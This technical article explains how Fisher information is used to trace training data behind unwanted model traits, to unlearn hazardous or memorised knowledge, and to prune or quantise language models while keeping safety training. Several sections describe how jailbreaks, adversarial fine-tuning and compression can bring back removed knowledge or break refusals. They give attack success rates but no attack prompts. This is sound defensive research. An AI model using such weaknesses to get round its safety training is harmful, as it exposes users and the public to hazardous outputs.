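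They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, half harmless and half bad, filtered the data and retrained the model. Concept Influence changed the model's "evil" score more reliably than ordinary influence functions on all four. They also tested a vector filter, which measures how strongly each training example activates the "evil" direction and uses neither gradients nor a Fisher matrix. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, excluding the time to prepare the inverse matrix. The vector filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions. On mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all, and the gradient-based methods were more reliable.

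On real data, the vector filter did better than influence functions and took less compute. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction score of 67 and an "evil" score of 0.8. This is a weak test because the harm was small even without filtering, but it suggests trying the vector filter first and keeping influence functions for data that doesn't resemble the behaviour being traced.

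### Tracing data and locating parameters

A successful trace doesn't show that particular parameters store the behaviour. The influence score adds up contributions from all the parameters, and a developer can test the total by retraining without knowing which parameters contributed to it. Gradient cosine similarity and the vector filter can trace data well without any Fisher matrix, so successful tracing is weak evidence that Fisher values identify the right parameters.

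Influence scores can be split by layer. Grosse and colleagues found that the most abstract influences were concentrated in the middle layers. In Bao and colleagues' tiny model, attention layers held 25% of the analysed parameters but contributed 14.5% of the total influence. These figures show where extra training on an example would change the model in a way that affects the response, but not whether changing those layers would remove the behaviour and leave other abilities intact. The inverse Fisher term in the score also raises the contribution of parameters with low Fisher information, which EWC and most pruning scores treat as unimportant.

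Splitting the score by parameter is even less meaningful, because the result depends on the coordinates. In the example with F = diag(9, 1) and gradients of (1, 1), the second parameter contributes 90% of the undamped score. If we instead take the sum and difference of the two parameters, each divided by √2, as coordinates for the same model, both gradients become (√2, 0). The score is still 1.11, but all of it now comes from the first coordinate.

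## Unlearning by weakening selected parameters

When a trace identifies the training data behind an unwanted behaviour, the most reliable remedy is to remove the data and train again. This is practical after a short fine-tuning run, but not for a model that took months to pretrain. Unlearning aims for a similar result by editing the finished model. A company may need it to honour a request to delete personal data, or to stop a model from reciting copyrighted books. In AI safety, unlearning usually aims to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for this knowledge but doesn't remove it, so a prompt that gets past the refusals can still elicit it.

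Most methods based on Fisher information look for parameters with a high forget-to-retain ratio, meaning their Fisher information is much higher on the forget set than on the retain set. They then weaken or change those parameters and leave the rest unchanged.

### How researchers judge unlearning

An unlearned model should do as well as before on the retain set, and about as well on the forget set as a model retrained without that data. The ideal score on the forget set isn't always zero, because the retrained model may still get some of it right by generalising from other data. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) describes a model that labels a Boeing as a mushroom after unlearning. A model that had never seen a Boeing would probably call it some other aircraft, so the strange answer reveals what the developer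 removed. Researchers therefore also run membership inference attacks, which use a model's outputs to guess whether it trained on a given example. Ideally, the attack flags the forgotten examples about as often for the unlearned model as for the retrained one.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes three common benchmarks for language models. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set and then try to make it forget some of the authors. MUSE uses news articles and books. In one version, the model must forget four of the seven Harry Potter novels but keep the information in a fan encyclopedia. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to test hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. A broad exam called MMLU measures the model's remaining abilities.

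TOFU allows an exact comparison because fine-tuning a second model without the chosen authors' data takes little compute. Models learn the hazardous knowledge tested by WMDP during general training, so it is hard to produce a version that never learned it. Researchers can only check whether accuracy falls towards 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. WMDP is the most relevant of the three to safety, but the Fisher results below come mostly from image classifiers, TOFU and memorised text.

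### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup's method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), edits a model without any further training:

1. Compute the diagonal Fisher on the full training set, F_D. The developer does this once and can then delete the data.
2. Compute the diagonal Fisher on the forget set, F_f.
3. Select each parameter for which F_f is greater than αF_D, where α is a threshold.
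4. Multiply each selected parameter by β = min(λF_D/F_f, 1), where λ sets the strength.

Suppose a parameter has a Fisher value of 8 on the forget set and 2 on the full training set, a ratio of 4. The method changes this parameter only if the threshold α is below 4. In that case, with λ = 1, β is 0.25, so a parameter of 0.6 becomes 0.15. Foster and colleagues mostly used α = 10, which would leave the parameter unchanged. With α = 10 and λ = 1, every selected parameter loses more than 90% of its value, so the method nearly sets it to zero.

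The rule uses the full training set because it usually differs little from the retain set, and a developer who receives many deletion requests can reuse the same values. But the full set also contains the forget set. If the forget set makes up a share s of the data, F_D is at least sF_f, so the ratio F_f/F_D can't exceed 1/s. This limit is 100 when the forget set is 1% of the data, but only 10 when it is 10%, so a threshold of α = 10 would select nothing in the latter case. An engineer would then have to lower α or compute the Fisher on the retain set separately.

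In 2020, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto had proposed using the same information to add random noise to the parameters instead, with more noise where a parameter matters more to the forget set than to the retain set. Foster and colleagues compared the two methods on the task of making ResNet-18, a small image network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, forget rockets. The table also includes two methods that retrain the network briefly without using Fisher information, and a later variant of SSD. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the share of rocket images that a membership inference attack identifies as training data.

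| Method | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.3 | 80.9 | 93.4 |
| Retrained without rockets | 72.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Fisher-scaled noise | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong labels for rockets | 73.3 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Imitating an incompetent network | 74.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SSD | 74.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Loss-free SSD | 75.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The noise reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Adding it took eight hours, while retraining took half an hour and SSD took two minutes. SSD changed only 1.7% of the parameters.

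Forgetting a whole class is an easy test, because the network only has to stop giving one answer. Foster and colleagues also tried to make a network trained on CIFAR-10 forget 100 random training images. SSD left accuracy on those images at 93.6%, close to the 94.1% of a network retrained without them. But the original network scored 95.3%, so doing nothing would have looked almost as successful, and the result provides little evidence that SSD can remove individual examples. SSD also lowered accuracy on the retained images from 90.7% to 88.7%. *Forget What Comes Next* describes a more sensitive test for language models. The test adds random noise to individual training texts. This noise is unrelated to the words, so any trace of it in the model shows that the model still retains information about that text.

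*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) introduces a variant of SSD that replaces the Fisher information with the importance measure from Aljundi's Memory Aware Synapses, which is the average size of the gradient of the output's squared length. This measure needs no labels, which helps when a developer has a collection of unwanted images but no record of how the model classified them. The variant did about as well as SSD overall, but the same threshold is not equivalent in the two methods. If a parameter's gradients are ten times larger on the forget set than on the full set, its Fisher ratio is 100, but its loss-free ratio is only 10.

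### Subtracting what the model learned

SSD shrinks parameters towards zero, which is seldom where they were before the model learned the forget set. Suppose a parameter was 1.0 before this learning and 1.2 afterwards. Multiplying it by 0.25 gives 0.3, which is further from the earlier value than leaving it alone. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, subtract an estimate of the change instead. They fine-tune the pretrained model θ₀ on the forget set alone to get θ_fgt, then edit the full model parameter by parameter:

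new θ = θ_full − w(θ_fgt − θ₀), with w = F_f / (F_f + F_r).

F_r is the Fisher value on the retain set. With values of 8 and 2, w is 0.8. If the estimated change is 0.2, the method subtracts 0.16, lowering the parameter from 1.2 to 1.04. A second version uses the sizes of the gradients instead of their squares, which gives w = 0.67 here. Squaring pushes the weights closer to 0 or 1.

The "Fisher" in this method is a batched estimate that treats the whole dataset as one batch. Comparing the two versions therefore tests whether squaring the average gradients helps, but doesn't test how a true diagonal Fisher would perform.

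Cai and colleagues tested both versions on TOFU with Llama-3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer the model can reproduce word for word, averaged over tests that removed 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set. NPO+ also trains on the retain set, but with a loss that treats the answers in the forget set as dispreferred.

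| Method | Forget set, 1B | Retain set, 1B | Forget set, 3B | Retain set, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.899 | 0.884 |
| Retrained model | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.066 | 0.887 |
| Gradient difference | 0.112 | 0.295 | 0.192 | 0.437 |
| NPO+ | 0.122 | 0.316 | 0.147 | 0.415 |
| Unweighted subtraction | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.058 | 0.304 |
| Gradient weights | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.082 | 0.563 |
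| Fisher weights | 0.080 | 0.414 | 0.092 | 0.613 |

Using either kind of weights removed more of the forget set and kept more of the retain set than the two training methods did. Compared with gradient weights, Fisher weights kept slightly more of the retain set and removed slightly less of the forget set. This difference may reflect the same trade-off at a different setting. Neither came close to the retrained model on the retain set, where the 1B model with Fisher weights still lost over 40% of its extraction strength.

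Some of the benefit comes from subtracting less. A single constant weight for all parameters gave reasonable results when Cai and colleagues chose the best constant, but performance depended heavily on that choice. Random weights gave very unstable results. Comparing the forget and retain gradients seems to help mainly by finding a good setting without a search. The comparison worked about as well with a fifth of the examples as with all of them.

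In the experiments, the model learned the material to be removed in a separate fine-tuning stage, so there is a copy of the model from before that stage. A developer trying to remove knowledge acquired in pretraining wouldn't have one. Fine-tuning the finished model further on the forget set and subtracting the resulting parameter change might work, but the tests don't cover hazardous knowledge.

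### Fisher-weighted adapters

Other methods use Fisher information to prepare a LoRA adapter before training it to forget. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that an ordinary adapter needed many training steps to forget the data completely. It therefore starts the adapter with a low-rank copy of the original weights, chosen to be most accurate where the forget-to-retain ratio is high. Training then acts from the first step on the parts of the matrix that seem most specific to the forget set.

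*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) describes a related kind of adapter for erasing unsafe concepts. To measure the importance of each row in the weight matrix, it divides each parameter's forget value by its retain value plus a small constant, sums these ratios across the row, and takes the square root. If the constant is too small, one poorly measured parameter could dominate its row even though it has little effect on either dataset. For example, a parameter with a forget value of 0.01 and a retain value of zero has a ratio of 10,000 when the constant is 10⁻⁶.

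*Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, scales the forget-set gradient by the inverse of the diagonal Fisher on the retain set. This resembles the parameter change behind an influence function and aims to remove the forget examples' effect. *FIRM* (2026) adapts the idea to organisations that keep their data private. Each organisation uses its own data to compute an adapter update, which gives the direction of the change, and Fisher values, which measure each parameter's sensitivity. A central server then merges the updates.

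### Removing memorised text by curvature

A developer who wants to stop a model from reciting its training data may not know which passages it has memorised. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removes memorised text without a forget set by deleting the parts of the weights with the lowest Fisher information on ordinary text.

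Directions used for memorisation can have low average curvature, even though earlier research linked memorised examples to high curvature. This is because each memorised passage depends on its own direction in parameter space. Suppose a shared direction has a squared gradient of 1 on all of 1,000 texts, while another direction has a squared gradient of 100 on one memorised text and zero on the others. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so the memorised direction ranks lower even though it matters far more for its own passage. If the developer knew the passage, the direction's forget-to-retain ratio would be enormous, and SSD would select the same direction.

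The procedure uses the K-FAC approximation:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and compute A and S for each chosen weight matrix, with labels sampled from the model.
2. Find the eigenvectors of A and S and rewrite the weight matrix W in these coordinates. Each coefficient belongs to one pair of eigenvectors.
3. Rank the pairs by the product of their eigenvalues, which is the estimated curvature.
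4. Keep the top pairs that together account for 60% of the total curvature, set the other coefficients to zero, and convert the matrix back.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They compared it with two methods that don't use Fisher information: BalancedSubnet, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to remove, and singular value decomposition (SVD), used here to remove the smallest components of the weight matrices. The table gives the percentage of memorised passages that each model still reproduced exactly. It also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

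| Method | Training text, 7B | Historical quotations, 7B | Perplexity, 7B | Historical quotations, 1B | Perplexity, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 | 98.5 | 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 | 57.0 | 25.4 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 | 27.7 | 26.5 |

BalancedSubnet did well on the kind of text it had trained on, but much worse on quotations that weren't on its list. The K-FAC edit removed both kinds of text. The Fisher matrix gave a clear advantage only on the smaller model. On the larger one, the SVD worked almost as well without curvature information. The K-FAC edit also needed some known passages, which the researchers used to choose which layers to edit.

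The edit worsened performance on some tasks as well as perplexity. The 7B model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions without a source and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, with a 78% drop on the names of company chief executives. A direction with low average curvature can therefore still be needed for a few tasks.

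### Shared parameters and thresholds

A parameter with a high ratio on the forget set may also serve other data. When SSD removed the class "baby" from the CIFAR-100 network, accuracy on the remaining classes fell to 44.1%, compared with 73.1% for a retrained network. CIFAR-100 also has classes for boys, girls, men and women, which probably rely on many of the same parameters. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that this sharing fundamentally limits methods that choose parameters by importance. Its method doesn't compute parameter importance, and instead initializes adapters from directions in which the model's hidden states vary widely on the forget set but little on the retain set.

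The threshold also needs care. Foster and colleagues varied α for the loss-free method while forgetting rockets:

| Threshold α | Accuracy on other classes (%) | Accuracy on rockets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 74.7 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 76.3 | 71.9 |

A wide range of thresholds works well here, but an engineer can't know in advance where that range lies. The researchers used thresholds from 5 to 50 for SSD across different networks and tasks, and they searched for its settings on only two classes, one of them rockets. With a larger image network and the class "lamp", SSD removed too little of the class, leaving accuracy on lamps at 36.9% when it should have been zero.

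A threshold also depends on how the code estimates Fisher information. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, found that the original SSD code uses the batched estimate, which can distort the ratio as well as the overall scale. Suppose a parameter's gradient is +1 on every forget example but randomly +1 or −1 across the full dataset. The correct ratio is 1. With batches of 64, the forget value is still 1 but the full-set value falls to about 1/64, so the ratio rises to about 64 and the parameter passes a threshold of 10. The original code would therefore forget more aggressively than its formula implies.

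### Variation between training seeds

A training seed is the number that determines a network's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. Researchers often train one network from a single seed and run each unlearning method on it several times. SSD in principle involves no random choices, so they report a single result for it with no margin of error. Lanyon and colleagues tested this practice by training 75 networks for each image task and running every unlearning method ten times on each network.

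The table shows how much results varied between trained networks when the task was to forget a whole class. The figures are standard deviations in percentage points, calculated from the paper's average variances. The "corrected" versions square each example's gradient before averaging.

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 0.3 | 11.0 |
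| SSD, corrected | 21.3 | 9.6 |
| Loss-free SSD, original code | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Loss-free SSD, corrected | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Imitating an incompetent network | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Wrong labels for the forgotten class | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The original SSD reliably removed the class, but the damage to other classes varied widely between networks. The corrected code did not reliably remove the class. The threshold is probably the cause, since Lanyon and colleagues kept α at 10 and note that the corrected version needs its own tuning. The paper describes the corrected versions as more stable across training seeds, but for SSD this is true only of accuracy on the other classes.

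Repeating the unlearning step on one network can't reveal this variation. If I is the number of trained networks and J the number of unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

(1/I)(variance between networks + variance between runs / J).

For the original SSD, the variance in accuracy on other classes is about 120 between networks and 40 between runs on the same network. Ten runs on one network therefore give a standard error of 11.1 points, while one run on each of ten networks gives 4.0. A 95% confidence interval two points wide would require almost 500 trained networks on average. The small differences between methods in the rocket table could easily change with another network.

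Lanyon and colleagues found the same problem in search ranking and in language models. Training several models is still practical on TOFU, where fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B takes about ten minutes, but repeating the pretraining in which a model learns hazardous knowledge would take far more compute.

### Knowledge that returns

An edit can make a model stop expressing knowledge without removing everything needed to recover it. Later fine-tuning may then bring the knowledge back, even if nobody intends it to. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memories, and they expect memorised text to resurface after further tuning. Even without more training, shifting the position of the prompts raised the average number of tokens the K-FAC model reproduced from a memorised passage from 6.6 to 13.3. The average for BalancedSubnet also doubled, from 4.6 to 9.8, so the weakness isn't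 specific to Fisher methods.

This matters most for hazardous knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes WMDP as particularly relevant to closed models that must remain secure against jailbreaks and adversarial fine-tuning. A low WMDP score right after unlearning is weak evidence that a model is secure against these attacks. A developer who offers fine-tuning to customers should repeat the test after typical fine-tuning runs.

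### Side effects on refusals

There is very little evidence on whether Fisher-based unlearning weakens refusals. The SSD experiments used image classifiers, and neither Cai and colleagues nor Merullo and colleagues reports an attack success rate. The closest language-model study, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), removes refusals on purpose, which the researchers found difficult with one Qwen model. Before unlearning, the model firmly advised a user against stepping in front of a truck. Afterwards, it answered the same question with a few lines of Python code. Unlearning can evidently damage safety-related answers without making a model comply with requests, but this experiment doesn't show whether removing other knowledge would do the same.

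The formulas suggest several ways that unlearning might weaken a model's refusals. One is through a retain set that contains no safety data. Suppose a parameter has a Fisher value of 8 on texts about pathogens, 0.5 on encyclopedia articles and 8 on requests that the model refuses. If the retain set contains only articles, the ratio of the pathogen value to the retain value is 16. SSD with α = 10 and λ = 1 then cuts the parameter to a sixteenth of its value, because the ratio is above α. If refusals make up a quarter of the retain set, the retain value rises to about 2.4 and the ratio falls to 3.4, so SSD leaves the parameter unchanged. Adding refusals may not be enough, however, because very confident refusals have low Fisher values.

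A forget set of harmful requests with harmful answers can cause a more direct problem. Let "yes" in the yes-or-no model again mean a refusal, with a probability of 0.999. The empirical Fisher is 0.998 when the dataset's answer is harmful, because the model gives that answer a very low probability, and 0.000001 when it is a refusal. A method that compares these values would rank the refusal parameter as almost perfectly specific to the forget set. Shrinking the parameter to near zero would lower the probability of a refusal to about 0.5. If the labels were sampled from the model, both values would be 0.001 and the method would not shrink the parameter. WMDP's biology forget set consists of research papers instead of answers to requests, which should reduce this risk.

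Deleting low-curvature directions to remove memorised passages could also delete directions that a model uses mainly to refuse requests. Refusals are probably rare in the training text that Merullo and colleagues used to estimate curvature, so those directions could have low average curvature.

Some developers have no retain data, for example because they had to delete it. In *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ren, Rammohan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a model that recognises emotions in speech. They made substitute data by slightly altering the forgotten recordings, and added an EWC penalty with Fisher values from the forget set. When the model had to forget 30 recordings, the penalty raised its average recall on the remaining data from 85.1% to 94.8%, while recall on the forgotten recordings stayed below chance. The paper doesn't compare this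 with an unweighted penalty, so the improvement may not come from the Fisher values. For a language model, substitutes made from hazardous text would be unlikely to cover refusals, and the developer would still need a separate set of harmful and harmless requests to check the model's refusals.

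## Pruning a model without losing its safety training

Unlike unlearning, which weakens parameters that matter for something unwanted, pruning removes parameters that seem to matter very little. Developers who prune a model rarely want to change what it refuses, but if they measure importance on ordinary text, they may remove parameters that matter mainly for refusals.

### The Fisher pruning score

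Removing a weight w is a step of −w in one parameter, with all the others held fixed. The rule KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd then reduces to a single term:

cost of removing w ≈ ½Fw²,

where F is the weight's diagonal Fisher value. A weight of 0.1 with F = 100 scores ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while a weight of 2 with F = 0.1 scores ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2. Pruning removes the lowest scores first, so it keeps the smaller weight. Magnitude pruning, which simply removes the weights closest to zero, would keep the larger one.

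The idea goes back to Optimal Brain Damage (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1989), which used the second derivative of the loss, rather than F, to estimate how much removing each weight would raise the training loss. Optimal Brain Surgeon (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) also accounted for interactions between weights. In 2018, Theis and colleagues used Fisher information for the same purpose, under the name Fisher pruning.

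Interactions between weights can matter a good deal. For two weights of 1 with the Fisher matrix used earlier, [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], the diagonal score for removing the first is 0.5. If the second can rise by 0.9 to compensate, the full matrix gives a score of only 0.095.

Some researchers rank weights by F alone and also call this Fisher pruning. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (Berman, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions with magnitude pruning on small image classifiers, without retraining. In place of ½Fw², it uses √F × |w|, which gives the same ranking. The table shows the share of the original accuracy each method kept, averaged over all pruning levels from 0% to 100% and over five seeds.

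| Network and data | Magnitude | F alone | Fw², scored once | Fw², re-scored at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.891 | 0.924 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.633 | 0.634 | 0.890 | 0.893 |
| Transformer, MNIST | 0.764 | 0.565 | 0.783 | 0.865 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.751 | 0.791 |

F alone did worse than magnitude in three of the four tests because it ignores how far each weight has to move. Fw² beat magnitude in three tests when the weights were scored once, and in all four when they were re-scored. The largest of these networks had about 546,000 parameters, so the results may not carry over to language models. Li and colleagues pruned a larger image network, VGG-13, and found that Fw² beat random pruning by 1.1 points of accuracy with 25% of the weights removed and by 6.0 points with 75% removed. They didn't compare Fw² with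 magnitude pruning.

Pruning also makes the problem of confident refusals worse, because it moves weights a long way. Suppose t in the yes-or-no model is a single weight of 6.9. Removing it lowers the refusal probability from 0.999 to 0.5. The quadratic rule estimates the KL divergence for this change as 0.024, but the actual value is 0.685.

Berman and colleagues also tested scores that average F over several points between the weight's current value and zero. In this example, the average F is 0.072 and the score becomes 1.7, which is too high, but a pruning method would no longer treat the weight as unimportant. Computing the exact version of this score took days on the transformers and did no better than re-scoring Fw², which took under 40 seconds. A faster version, which shrinks all the weights together, took under two minutes. These tests measured average accuracy on images, so they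 don't show whether path averaging would help with rare, confident behaviour such as refusals.

### SNIP and Wanda

Most studies of pruning and safety use simpler scores. SNIP multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss, takes the absolute value, and averages over the calibration data, the examples used to compute the scores. This is a first-order estimate of how much removing the weight would change the loss on each example. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input on the calibration data. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 4 scores 2, and a weight of 1 with a typical input of 1 scores 1, so Wanda keeps the smaller weight. Wanda needs no gradients, so it takes much less compute than SNIP.

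Neither score is Fisher information, so results for them are only indirect evidence about Fisher pruning. With the same labels, SNIP is the average of |wg|, where g is the gradient, and the empirical Fisher score is half the average of (wg)². The Fisher score is therefore more sensitive to rare, large effects. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and there are four examples. If the first weight has gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1, its SNIP score is 1 and its Fisher score is 0.5. If the second has gradients of 0, 0, 0 and 3, its scores are 0.75 and 1.125, so SNIP ranks the first weight higher and Fisher ranks the second higher.

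Wanda's link to Fisher information comes through K-FAC, which estimates a weight's Fisher value as the average squared input times the average squared output gradient. In the version that Wei and colleagues used, Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output. These weights share the same output gradient, so ranking them by ½Fw², using this estimate for F, gives the same order as Wanda. The two rankings differ when K-FAC's approximation is poor or when a method compares weights across outputs or layers.

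### A pruning run that takes safety into account

1. **Choose the calibration data.** According to *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025), the default is 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long. Such text probably contains few refusals, so an engineer should add harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests that look harmful with helpful answers. For a Fisher score, the model should generate the responses itself.
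2. **Score the weights on each kind of data separately.** If refusals make up 5% of a mixed set, a weight with a Fisher value of 1 on refusals and 0 elsewhere averages only 0.05. Keeping every weight that ranks high on either kind of data avoids this dilution.
3. **Remove a small share of the weights, then score the rest again.** Some methods remove whole attention heads or channels, which speeds up ordinary hardware more than scattered zeros do. They add up the scores within each unit.
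4. **Measure the ASR, refusals of harmless requests, and capability at every level.** The test prompts should come from a different source than the calibration data.
5. **Stop at the last level where all three are acceptable.** If the model then gets further training to recover lost abilities, repeat the measurements afterwards.

*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for the third step. It compares importance rankings in Llama models before and after pruning, using both the empirical Fisher and a first-order score similar to SNIP. The correlation between the before and after rankings was 0.95 to 0.98 with 10% pruning, but only 0.69 to 0.77 with 50%. Units in the middle of the ranking, which are closest to the cut-off at moderate pruning levels, moved most.

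Re-scoring is especially important when one weight can make up for the loss of another. Let t = a + b in the yes-or-no model, with a and b both 4. Each weight scores only 0.0027, because the model would still refuse with probability 0.98 without it. A method that scores only once could remove both and lower the probability to 0.5. But removing a raises b's score to 0.14, about 53 times higher.

The fourth step requires testing whether the model still follows instructions. When Salim and colleagues pruned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while its knowledge declined more slowly. They warn that perplexity doesn't detect this kind of damage. They didn't test refusals, but a model that can't follow instructions may fail to refuse simply because it no longer answers coherently.

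### What pruning does to refusals

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed 12.5% to 25% of the layers from four small language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the layers that changed their input least. The original models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. But scores on mathematics and function calling (producing commands for other software) fell to at most 7% of their original values, so the drop in refusals was part of much wider damage. The study didn't check whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful.

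Recovery training restored refusals when its data included safety examples and left them low when it didn't. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After recovery with safety examples, the model was overcautious again and refused 59% of harmless prompts. After recovery without them, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A score that averages correct behaviour on both kinds of prompt would barely change, from 73% for the original model to 72% for the one recovered without safety examples.

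In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested whether safety data helps during calibration. They used Wanda to prune two Llama chat models by 50%, with either refusals or ordinary instructions as calibration data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, on 100 harmful prompts used alone, with adversarial text added, or with manipulated sampling and no chat formatting.

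| Model | Plain prompts | Adversarial text | Manipulated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unpruned | 16 | 9 | 27 |
| Wanda, refusals | 17 | 13 | 26 |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Magnitude | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, unpruned | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Wanda, refusals | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 4 | 13 | 12 |

Calibrating on refusals kept the models closer to their original behaviour, mainly under attack. Compared with calibrating on ordinary instructions, it lowered Llama-2's average accuracy on five general tasks by about two points and barely lowered Llama-3's. For Llama-2, switching from magnitude pruning to Wanda made a bigger difference than changing the calibration data.

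The benefit may be smaller in practice. The calibration refusals and the test prompts both came from AdvBench. Calibrating on refusals alone could also make the model refuse more harmless requests, but Chhabra and Khalili don't report those refusals. They also replaced the ordinary data with refusals instead of combining the two, so the best mixture is unknown.

Two other methods protect or restore parts of the network that seem to matter for safety. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) preserves parts linked to alignment when it detects an adversarial prompt. With 30% pruning on three models, its refusal rates were up to 50% higher than those of a similar method without this protection. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) repairs the damage after pruning in models that process images and text. It scores the weights on safety data to find pruned neurons that were important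 for safety.

Pruning can strengthen refusals or weaken them. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), a pruning method designed to remove unsafe behaviour raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. Wei and colleagues found that removing the weights with the lowest safety scores made a model slightly harder to attack. How pruning affects safety therefore depends on which weights it removes as well as how many.

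These studies don't show whether Fisher scores preserve refusals better than simpler scores do. Chhabra and Khalili compared Wanda with magnitude pruning, Dhoka and colleagues ranked whole layers, and *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* used Wanda, SNIP and SparseGPT, another pruning method. A direct test would prune the same language model with Fw², SNIP, Wanda and magnitude, using the same calibration data. Until someone runs that test, Wanda with some refusals in the calibration data is a reasonable default, because it takes little compute and at least some evidence supports it.

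### Quantisation

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each number with fewer bits. Replacing w in the quadratic rule with each weight's rounding error e gives an estimate of the damage, ½ΣFe². A 4-bit number can take 16 values and an 8-bit number 256, so over the same range the gaps between values are about 16 times wider with 4 bits. If rounding errors behave like random noise, the estimated damage is about 256 times greater, because the errors are squared. Rounding to 4 bits still changes most large weights much less than pruning them would.

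The evidence roughly fits this estimate. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found no clear change in safety behaviour in any 8-bit model, but found changes in some 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. *Q-resafe* (2025) also reports more damage with fewer bits.

The effect of quantisation on refusals doesn't depend only on the number of bits, though. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites a study by Kadadekar in which some quantised models changed their refusal rate by up to 57 points, while no model in one common 4-bit format changed by more than 3. It also cites work by Razan and Shivam, who compared real 4-bit errors with random noise. Treating the errors as noise predicted too few broken refusals, so the estimate above is probably too optimistic. The refusals that broke were the ones the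 original model gave with the least confidence. Fisher information is high on such borderline prompts, so it may predict damage from quantisation better than damage from pruning, which makes larger changes.

Chhabra and Khalili suggest that quantised models tend to stay safer than pruned ones because quantisation better preserves the single direction in a model's activations that largely controls whether it refuses. After quantisation, this direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, compared with 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning. Among pruned models, however, this similarity predicts safety poorly. In both Llama models, calibrating Wanda on refusals changed the direction more than calibrating it on ordinary instructions did, yet the resulting models were mostly safer.

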